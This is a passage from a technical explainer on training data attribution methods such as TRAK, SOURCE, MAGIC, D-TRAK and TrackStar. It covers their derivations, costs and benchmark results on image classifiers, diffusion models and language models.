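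In a November 2026 study, Sindlinger and colleagues kept only the facts that a model failed to learn without their sources, which avoids the problem of facts that survive the sources' removal. The models were GPT-2-style networks trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers tested four grammatical patterns in the same way, including the agreement in "The boy hurt himself".

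On average the top-scoring sentences were relevant, but many did not contain the fact or pattern. The number that didn't varied with the target, the model's size and the method. The methods tested were TrackStar, K-FAC (a simpler form of EK-FAC) and a gradient similarity like TracIn's. TRAK was not tested, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

### SOURCE and models that stop early

TRAK computes all its gradients at the end of training and treats the final parameters as a minimum. Its estimates can therefore be wrong if training stops early, as in the earlier example of fitting one number to 1, 2, 3 and 10. If training starts at 0 and takes five steps with a learning rate of 0.1, it stops at 1.64, short of the minimum at 4. Repeating the five steps without the last point's contribution ends at 0.65, so the point's true effect is 0.99. The influence function, computed at 1.64, gives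 $(10 - 1.64)/4 = 2.09$, and TRAK's formula gives the same value with the residual as the loss weight. Both overestimate the effect because they estimate how far removing the point would shift the minimum, which training doesn't reach in five steps.

Unrolling avoids this by differentiating through the training steps. Each example $i$ has a weight $w_i$ on its loss, so the final output is a function of these weights. Its derivative with respect to $w_i$ estimates the effect of removing example $i$. In the small example, this derivative is 0.94. However, an exact calculation normally has to keep the parameters from every step in memory.

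In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced SOURCE, which needs only a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each one. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ then multiplies an example's average gradient by

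$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

When $\eta K\sigma$ is large, SOURCE's factor is nearly $1/(n\sigma)$, the factor an influence function uses. When $\eta K\sigma$ is small, SOURCE's factor is about $\eta K/n$, because training hasn't run long enough to move the parameters far in that direction. Leaving out $1/n$, with $\eta K = 10$ and curvature $\sigma = 0.001$, the influence function's factor is 1,000 and SOURCE's is 9.95. In the small example, using one segment with the gradient averaged over all five steps gives 0.91. SOURCE also accounts for how later segments erase part of the effect of earlier ones.

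Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with TRAK, TracIn and EK-FAC influence functions on regression, image and text tasks. With ten training runs for each method, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9. Even on that task, removing the training images it ranked highest caused more misclassifications than removing those chosen by the other methods. SOURCE's advantage was larger for networks whose training stopped after three passes over the data and for networks trained on one dataset and then another. In those settings, SOURCE with one run usually beat the other methods with ten.

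SOURCE, the method from Bae and colleagues, needs more computation than EK-FAC, multiplied by the number of checkpoints, usually six. The comparison with single-model TRAK may also have been somewhat unfair to TRAK, because they projected to 20,480 dimensions for CIFAR-10 whether it had one model or ten, and small ensembles do better with smaller projections.

### MAGIC and the exact derivative

Ilyas and Engstrom removed the approximation in 2025 with MAGIC, which computes the exact derivative of the output with respect to every $w_i$ by working backwards through the whole training run. It saves memory by recomputing stretches of training instead of storing them, so for $T$ steps it holds on the order of $\log T$ states at a time. It predicts a retrained model's output by adding up the derivatives for the removed examples.

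Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on single training runs with a fixed seed, removing a random 1 percent of the data. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, while the best existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, reached about 0.25. MAGIC scored 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with LoRA on about 300,000 instructions, where the other methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC to show them on the same plot.

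The gap between 0.96 and 0.25 reflects a difference in aims as well as accuracy, because TRAK estimates effects averaged over training runs. Lee and colleagues compared MAGIC's rankings of the same blocks of text across different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and found rank correlations of at most 0.09. If single-run effects correlate at 0.09, only about 9 percent of their variance is common to all runs. Even a perfect estimate of the average effects would then correlate at only $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$ with the effects in one run. Nobody has measured the shared variance for CIFAR-10, but TRAK's 0.25 may be closer to the limit for an averaging method than it looks.

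MAGIC takes 15 minutes on an A100 to score the training examples for one CIFAR-10 photograph, three to five times as long as training a network. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC needs a new backward pass for every photograph, so all 10,000 test photographs would take 104 days. TRAK computes the training gradients once for each model, and then needs only one more gradient per model for each additional photograph. By Ilyas and Engstrom's estimate, TRAK therefore becomes faster somewhere between 20 and 100 photographs. By Park and colleagues' timing of 20 minutes for an ensemble of 20 models, it would become faster with far fewer photographs.

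MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, and with many standard recipes it doesn't. Ilyas and Engstrom found that treating the first few hundred steps as fixed pretraining often solves this, but the scores then leave out anything the model learned in those steps.

Long training runs are harder. Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to all 30,518 training steps of a model with 86 million parameters. The backward derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 44.7 percent of the scores came out infinite or undefined. When they capped the derivative's size, every score was finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. They measured each LDS on 12 subsets, too few to distinguish such values from zero.

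MAGIC again worked well over short stretches of training. In four 100-step windows with a 152-million-parameter model, the median LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. In the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when a window was extended to 400 steps, although the batches were also smaller. An exact derivative describes only very small changes, and in a long run even a small deletion can eventually change the course of training.

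TRAK is no longer the most accurate method for either kind of question. SOURCE usually predicts average behaviour better from the same number of runs, and MAGIC is far better for a single short run when few examples change. TRAK is still practical when someone wants scores for thousands of examples, because it stores compressed training gradients and reuses them, while EK-FAC recomputes training gradients for each new query. Each method's developers made the comparisons that favour it.

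### Noise in the test itself

An LDS depends on how many times the tester retrains. To address this, Vary and colleagues trained models in November 2026 on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, with 40 seeds per half, and on 400 halves each of QNLI and WikiText-2, with 20 seeds per half. They used these models to test TRAK, EK-FAC, SOURCE and TracIn.

For any one example of interest, retraining noise lowers every method's correlation by about the same factor, so it does not change which method scores highest. But it distorts comparisons between papers. On CIFAR-10, Bae and colleagues averaged 20 runs per subset, while Park and colleagues averaged five. Vary and colleagues estimate that perfect predictions would score about 0.92 in the 20-run test and 0.77 in the five-run test.

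Their remedy needs only two runs per subset. The difference between the two runs shows how large the noise is, and subtracting the noise variance from the output variance removes most of the bias. Reproducing the standard five-run LDS this way took a half to a fifth as many retrainings.

Using few subsets also biases the rank correlation toward zero. If the true value is 0.4, the bias is about 0.004 with 100 subsets and nearly 0.08 with four. After correcting for this bias, Vary and colleagues got the same accuracy from 32 subsets as the usual formula gives with 96.

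The attribution scores contain noise as well, which larger ensembles reduce. If $c$ is the variance of that noise in one member's predictions relative to the variance of the signal, Vary and colleagues predict the LDS of $E$ members from that of $K$ members by

$$\text{LDS}_E \approx \text{LDS}_K\sqrt{\frac{1 + c/K}{1 + c/E}}.$$

Two ensemble members were usually enough to predict the LDS of larger ensembles to within 0.008. TRAK members built from a single CIFAR-10 network were so noisy that the prediction needed five of them.

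The formula also fits the results that Park and colleagues published three years earlier.

| Task | TRAK ensemble size | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 1 | 0.096 |
| CIFAR-2 | 5 | 0.203 |
| CIFAR-2 | 100 | 0.516 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.271 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.413 |
| QNLI | 10 | 0.416 |
| QNLI | 100 | 0.589 |

On CIFAR-2, the values for one model and for 100 models imply that $c$ is about 39. With that value, the formula predicts 0.205 for five models, and the reported value is 0.203. The match is this close partly by luck, because the formula assumes an average of finished scores and some settings differed between the experiments. Still, the match suggests that nearly all of the variation in a single model's TRAK predictions is noise, and that even an unlimited ensemble would reach only about 0.61.

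### Does the size of the subsets matter?

Most published LDS values come from removing half the training set, but users more often ask about removing a few examples. Park and colleagues tested whether TRAK was too closely fitted to half-size subsets. They used scores from CIFAR-2 networks trained on half the data to predict the outputs of networks trained on three quarters of it. Photographs with a high LDS at one subset size also tended to have a high LDS at the other. Bae and colleagues found that the ranking of methods usually stayed the same as the subset size changed.

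The correlations fell sharply for every method, however, when only one example was removed. Noise alone could explain this. If the effects of removing individual examples add up, removing a random half of CIFAR-10 produces 12,500 times as much variance in the output as removing one random photograph, while the random seed adds about the same noise in both cases. For a typical photograph, the noise would then have about 43,000 times the variance of the removal's effect. Even with 20 runs per deletion, a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.02. A low leave-one-out correlation is therefore very weak evidence against a method, though a high LDS on half-size subsets does not prove that the method's individual scores are right.

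The same calculation shows why Ilyas and Engstrom needed to fix the seed. If they had removed 1 percent of CIFAR-10 and trained one model per subset with varying seeds, perfect predictions of the average output would have scored only about 0.1.

### The limit set by adding up scores

Because all these methods add up individual scores, interactions between training examples limit how well any of them can do. The two copies of a photograph from earlier, which raise a margin by 0.4 if at least one is present, show this limit. In random halves of the training set, it is about equally likely that neither copy is present, only the first, only the second, or both. The margin rises by 0 in the first case and by 0.4 in the other three. The best additive prediction gives each copy a score of 0.2 and adds a constant of 0.1, so the predicted rise is 0.1 with neither copy, 0.3 with one and 0.5 with both.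 These predictions have a correlation of 0.82 with the true values, the highest that any pair of scores can reach.

Park and colleagues acknowledge this limit and chose the margin as their output function to raise it, because earlier work had found that additive datamodels predict the margin well. The limit still depends on how much data the test removes. When Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC, its predictions were nearly perfect with 1 percent of the data removed but less accurate with 20 percent removed, where its straight-line approximation was worse.

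Additivity cannot account for all of TRAK's errors, because datamodels are also additive and predict retraining better when fitted to enough trained networks. Park and colleagues found that TRAK and datamodels tend to do well on the same CIFAR-2 photographs. Interactions between training examples would produce that pattern, because they limit both methods on the same photographs, but so would retraining noise that varies between photographs.

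## What had to change for image generators and large language models?

Park and colleagues designed TRAK mainly for classifiers, which make a prediction in a single pass and have one correct class for each example. An image generator builds a picture over many steps and has no correct class. A large language model produces one token at a time, its gradients can have billions of entries, and its training set may contain hundreds of millions of texts. Pretraining such a model even twice usually costs too much, which rules out both TRAK's ensemble and the retraining needed to compute an LDS.

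### Storing a billion gradients

At two bytes per entry, one gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes. The gradients of a billion training examples would take 16 million terabytes. Projecting each gradient to 4,096 dimensions reduces the total to

$$10^9 \times 4096 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 8.2\ \text{terabytes}.$$

That is manageable for one model, but an ensemble of 100 would need about 820 terabytes. A program can instead score and discard each training gradient right after computing it. It must then compute all the gradients again for each new set of queries.

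### Scoring single steps of image generation

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, a program mixes an image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ and adjusts the network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise from the mixture:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad L(x;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \epsilon\rVert^2\right].$$

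The noise level $t$ usually runs from 1 to 1,000, and higher levels leave less of the image. Suppose a pixel has a value of 1, the noise is 0.5, and the two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6. The mixture is then $0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$. If the network predicts noise of 0.4, its error is −0.1 and the loss is 0.01. Removing the predicted noise gives an estimate of the original pixel, $(1.1 - 0.6 \times 0.4)/0.8 = 1.075$. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

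*The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) used the model's loss on an image as a stand-in for the probability of generating that image. The probability would be the most natural output to attribute, but its gradient takes too much computation, and a model with a low loss on an image is generally more likely to generate it. The paper also attributed each denoising step separately, a method that later papers call Journey TRAK.

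For step $t$, the method estimates the final image from the partly denoised one, adds fresh noise at level $t$, and uses the loss on the result as the model output function. It needs only one gradient per training image, because a training image changes the parameters only through the gradient of its loss. Linearizing the network's whole output would take 3,072, one for each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image. The method reuses the same training gradients for every step, so scoring another step takes only one more gradient per model.

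Scoring training images at each step can show when a feature of the generated image forms. For a generated picture of a horse, Georgiev and colleagues repeatedly restarted generation from intermediate steps and checked how often the result was a horse. The proportion rose rapidly between steps 650 and 500 (the numbering counts down to the finished image). Once it began to rise, horses appeared among the training images with the highest scores. After it neared 100%, horses also appeared among those with the most negative scores. Their explanation is that nothing could then change the picture from being a horse, so these images were counting against features that were still undecided, such as its colour.

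The method kept TRAK's ensemble, using 100 models for CIFAR-10 and 50 for MS COCO. On both datasets, its scores predicted the loss of retrained models throughout the denoising process, while similarity in pixels or CLIP embeddings predicted it for only part of the process. Removing the highest-scoring training images also changed the generated images more than removing the most similar ones.

### D-TRAK's unexpected function

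If the loss is the output to be explained, TRAK's derivation calls for the gradient of the loss as the features. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, found that other functions worked better. Their method, D-TRAK, uses the squared size of the network's prediction, which ignores the true noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right].$$

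They still used the LDS to test how well the scores predicted the ordinary loss. The table gives results for generated images, with gradients averaged over 10 or 100 noise levels. CIFAR-2 here consists of 5,000 photographs of cars and horses, CelebA contains faces, and the ArtBench sets contain paintings in two or five styles.

| Training data | TRAK, 10 levels | TRAK, 100 levels | D-TRAK, 10 levels | D-TRAK, 100 levels |
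|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.058 | 0.159 | 0.188 | 0.257 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.022 | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.161 |
| CelebA | 0.070 | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.215 |
| ArtBench-2 | 0.078 | 0.200 | 0.242 | 0.265 |
| ArtBench-5 | 0.088 | 0.195 | 0.216 | 0.239 |

D-TRAK with 10 noise levels beat TRAK with 100 on every dataset. All these scores come from a single model with ridge regularization, and Zheng and colleagues chose the ridge constant that gave the best LDS on the same benchmark. The absolute scores are therefore somewhat inflated, but both methods had the same advantage.

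D-TRAK did better than TRAK in removal tests, as it had on the LDS. Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 CIFAR-2 images that each method scored highest and retrained the model, which then produced noticeably different pictures from the same random seeds. The median pixel distance from the originals was 8.97 for D-TRAK and 5.90 for TRAK. Journey TRAK had a lower LDS than D-TRAK in every comparison, but the test was unfair to it because Zheng and colleagues averaged its step-by-step scores to explain a finished image.

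### Why does the wrong function work better?

Write $r = \epsilon_\theta - \epsilon$ for the network's error and $J$ for the derivatives of its prediction with respect to the parameters. For one noise draw, the two gradients are

$$\nabla_\theta L = 2\,r^\top J, \qquad \nabla_\theta \lVert\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2 = 2\,(\epsilon + r)^\top J.$$

In the single-pixel example, the loss multiplies $J$ by −0.2 and D-TRAK's function multiplies it by 0.8. Zheng and colleagues suggest that their function retains more of the information in $J$. They tested this by replacing the vector in front of $J$ with mixtures of $\epsilon_\theta$ and $-\epsilon$. An equal mixture, which gives the loss gradient, had the lowest LDS. The LDS rose toward both ends, even the end that uses only $-\epsilon$, without the network's prediction.

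This may be because $r$ is small and erratic by the end of training, so a gradient built from it carries little information about how the network represents an image. That would also explain why D-TRAK did best with the final checkpoint, while TRAK often did better with an earlier one. The margin solves a similar problem for classifiers.

*Concept-TRAK* (2025) offers a related explanation, that random noise makes the loss gradient unreliable unless one averages over many draws. More averaging did help on CIFAR-2, where TRAK's LDS with 4,096 projection dimensions rose from 0.051 with 10 noise levels to 0.155 with 1,000, but D-TRAK reached 0.162 with only 10. On ArtBench-2, TRAK closed the gap with D-TRAK when it used 1,000 noise levels and its best checkpoint.

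*Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that the change in loss is the wrong thing to measure, because two models can make very different predictions and still be equally far from the true noise. Their method, DAS, estimates the squared distance between the original and retrained models' predictions. In their view, D-TRAK works because its function also leaves out the true noise, although it reduces a whole image of predictions to a single number.

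One of Zheng and colleagues' experiments is evidence against this explanation of D-TRAK's LDS. When they used the squared prediction as the output to predict, D-TRAK's LDS fell to 0.006 on held-out images and 0.002 on generated ones. The squared prediction therefore supplies good features for predicting the loss, but it is not a better output to explain. DAS may still be the better method. In another group's later comparison, it had a higher LDS than D-TRAK on three of four datasets and nearly the same LDS on the fourth.

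### Weighting groups of parameters

*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) divided a fine-tuned image generator's parameters into 128 groups and computed D-TRAK scores from each group alone. Some groups' scores predicted the results of retraining far better than others, so the paper introduced a way to learn how much weight to give each group.

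The method gives each group $j$ a non-negative weight $w_j$, which multiplies that group's part of the gradient for the example of interest. It leaves the training gradients alone, so a program can process them once and reuse them while the weights change. Since nobody knows the true effects, the method treats the $K$ training examples with the highest current scores as if they were correct, and adjusts the weights to maximize

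$$\frac{\text{average score of the top } K \text{ examples}}{\text{length of the vector of all scores}}.$$

It then finds the new top examples and repeats, usually finishing in under a minute. The objective rewards scores that stand out from the rest, whether or not they are right, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weights inherit some of the original method's biases. Retraining provides an independent check:

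| Model and data | Method | LDS without weights | LDS with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, ArtBench-2 | TRAK | 0.184 | 0.222 |
| Stable Diffusion, ArtBench-2 | D-TRAK | 0.227 | 0.252 |
| Stable Diffusion, ArtBench-2 | DAS | 0.305 | 0.316 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | TracIn | 0.114 | 0.239 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | TRAK | 0.169 | 0.233 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-103 | TRAK | 0.127 | 0.146 |

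On ImageNet, TracIn with the weights matched TRAK, even though TracIn doesn't use an inverse matrix. The inverse may therefore work partly by reducing the influence of whole layers that carry little useful information.

The weights can also target one aspect of a picture. Li and colleagues generated images that combined a subject, a style and a background, each present in 20 training images. With weights learned for subjects, the share of D-TRAK's top ten training images that showed the right subject rose from 19 to 51 percent. The subjects tested had played no part in learning the weights. This share measures relevance rather than the effect of retraining.

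Other work tries to avoid gradients when scoring a new image. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) computes compact embeddings from the diffusion model's ordinary forward pass and trains them to reproduce a gradient-based score.

### TrackStar and pretraining data

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied attribution to everything an 8-billion-parameter model had read in pretraining, 365 million passages from a web collection called C4. Their method, TrackStar, turns the loss gradient of each passage or query into a vector and scores a pair by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

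$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(z_i, z) = \frac{G(z_i)\cdot G(z)}{\lVert G(z_i)\rVert\,\lVert G(z)\rVert}.$$

The first step divides each entry of the gradient by its typical size. The training algorithm already tracks $V$, the average squared gradient of each parameter, so this step takes little extra work. The division has to come before projection, because each number in the projected gradient mixes many parameters.

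$P$ then compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. To avoid a single huge random matrix, TrackStar multiplies the gradient of a weight matrix by a smaller random matrix on each side. Reducing a 4,096 × 4,096 gradient to 64 × 64 this way takes two matrices with about 262,000 entries each, whereas an ordinary projection to the same size would need one with 69 billion.

$R$ corresponds to TRAK's $\Phi^\top\Phi$. Both vectors contain $R^{-1/2}$, so their dot product contains $R^{-1}$. Chang and colleagues found that the top passages often just shared the query's wording, such as "is located in the following country", so they mixed in a second matrix, computed from the queries' own gradients, which reduces the influence of whatever the queries have in common. For C4, this second matrix had 99 percent of the weight.

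The last step, which TRAK lacks, divides each vector by its length. Gradients add up over a passage's tokens, so without this step long or repetitive passages can outrank relevant ones. On C4, it mattered more than any other correction that Chang and colleagues tested.

They could not feasibly retrain the model, so they used what they call a tail-patch test. Starting from the finished model, they took one more training step on a high-scoring passage and measured how much this raised the probability of the query's answer. They averaged the increase over the top ten passages for each of 5,415 facts. They also used the reciprocal-rank score from the mT5 experiment to measure how highly each method ranked a passage that states the fact.

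The first comparison searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

| Method | Reciprocal-rank score | Rise in answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 text search | 0.592 | 0.41 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02 |
| Dot product of loss gradients | 0.064 | 0.35 |
| Cosine of loss gradients | 0.266 | 0.65 |
| Cosine with $R$ from training data | 0.290 | 0.85 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 |

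TRAK failed with millions of candidates, although the same implementation scored 0.401 when it had to choose among only 300 per fact. In the larger set, a few wrongly inflated scores are enough to fill the top ten. Chang and colleagues attribute most of the failure to the lack of normalization and to TRAK's margin, which treats a whole passage as one prediction instead of handling each token separately. They used a single model, so the result does not show how an ensemble would have done.

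### Passages that state a fact and passages that move the model

Across all of C4, BM25 scored 0.687 at finding passages that state the fact, and TrackStar scored 0.338. But training on the passages TrackStar chose raised the answer's probability by 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. In the first comparison, training on Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52 points, less than training on TrackStar's choices did.

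Many of TrackStar's top passages support an answer indirectly. For a query about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. For a query about a person named Alemayehu who died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, which could help a model guess the country from the name. A few top passages were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement for a question about Cadillac. Passages that state the fact ranked higher as models grew and trained on more data, so larger models may rely on them more.

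The tail-patch test measures how one more training step on a passage changes a finished model. It can miss a passage from which the model learned a fact early in training, because the passage's gradient may now be small and another step on it would change almost nothing. The test also favours gradient methods over text search, because the effect of a single step is, to first order, also a dot product of gradients. It cannot replace retraining without the passage, although retraining mT5 revealed a similar gap between passages that state a fact and those that affect the answer.

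### Bergson's comparison on GPT-2

TrackStar's developers did not report an LDS. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports one for an open-source library of the same name from EleutherAI, a research group. The library collects gradients, compresses them, applies one of several curvature corrections, and either stores the results for later searches or scores the training data as it goes. It can score individual tokens, and it includes TRAK, TrackStar, EK-FAC, SOURCE and MAGIC.

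They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText and compared four methods on 50 test passages, using 400 retrained models.

| Method | LDS | Main work for a new query |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | A backward pass through the whole training run |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | Gradients and curvature from several checkpoints |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | Comparison with uncompressed training gradients |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | One gradient and a search of the stored vectors |

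As on CIFAR-10, part of MAGIC's lead comes from predicting one particular training run, which the other methods do not attempt. TrackStar probably scored low because of compression. It kept 1,024 numbers per module of the network, while EK-FAC did not compress.

Quirke and colleagues timed MAGIC, EK-FAC and TrackStar for a single query on one A100, but did not time SOURCE. With many queries, the speed ranking depends on how much work each method can reuse. At the speed it ran on CIFAR-10, MAGIC would take as long for 50 queries as 150 to 250 training runs. TrackStar computes its training vectors once, so each further query adds little time, but storing the vectors took 87 terabytes for C4.

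They advise using the method closest to MAGIC that time and hardware allow. But MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints from training, so someone who downloads only a finished model can use them only on their own fine-tuning. For example, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on biosecurity-related text and used MAGIC to score every token. Removing the highest-scoring 10 percent of tokens and retraining raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, while removing a random 10 percent raised it by 0.003.

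### What remains of TRAK

| Part of TRAK | D-TRAK | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Random projection | Yes | Yes, from both sides |
| Inverse of the gradient matrix | Yes, with a ridge constant | Yes, mixed with the queries' matrix |
| Gradient of the margin | No, squared prediction | No, loss |
| Loss weights | No | No |
| Soft-thresholding | No | No |
| Ensemble | Optional | No |

The loss weights disappear from TRAK's formula when the loss is also the output, because the derivative of the loss with respect to itself is always 1. They also matter less for language models than for classifiers. Chang and colleagues calculated weights between 0.6 and 1 for their candidate passages, and these barely affected the results.

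Giving up the ensemble is the larger loss, since averaging five models instead of using one doubled TRAK's LDS on the original CIFAR-2 task. The loss seems smaller for diffusion models. With 100 noise levels on the car and horse photographs, going from one model to eight raised D-TRAK's LDS from 0.249 to 0.278 and TRAK's from 0.175 to 0.207. Ridge regularization may already remove much of the noise that an ensemble would average away. Nobody knows whether the same is true of pretraining a large language model, and finding out would take several pretraining runs. Quirke and colleagues still recommend averaging over runs where possible.

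### Combining predictions instead of parameters

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses projection to reduce the number of backward passes that MAGIC needs, whereas TRAK uses it to compress the parameters. The exact scores form a matrix $Y$ with one row per prediction and one column per training example. MAGIC computes one row per pass, so explaining 500 predictions takes 500 passes. Because differentiation is linear, a single pass can instead compute any weighted sum of the rows, $z^\top Y$.

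After $B$ passes, Chen and colleagues' method estimates each row by its projection onto the span of the $B$ measured sums. Finding that projection takes one extra forward pass through training for each backward pass. The weights $z$ could be random, as in TRAK's projection, but they found better ways to choose them. One version, MAGE, follows the main directions among the predictions' gradients and reconstructs $Y$ most accurately. Another, SPELL, keeps predictions with large scores from dominating and has the highest LDS.

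They tested 500 predictions with 50 passes, removing 1 percent of the training data.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | GPT-2-style model, short stories |
|---|---|---|
| SPELL, 50 passes | 0.335 | 0.393 |
| Random combinations, 50 passes | 0.246 | 0.319 |
| MAGIC, 500 passes | 0.909 | 0.995 |

SPELL used a tenth of the backward passes and kept 37 to 39 percent of MAGIC's LDS, only slightly more than the roughly 32 percent we would expect if the predictions had nothing in common. That estimate assumes 500 orthogonal rows of equal length. Fifty evenly mixed sums would then capture a tenth of each row's squared length, and the LDS would be about $\sqrt{0.1}$ of MAGIC's. Knowing which training examples matter for one prediction seems to help little in finding those that matter for another, which limits how much computation any method can save by combining predictions.
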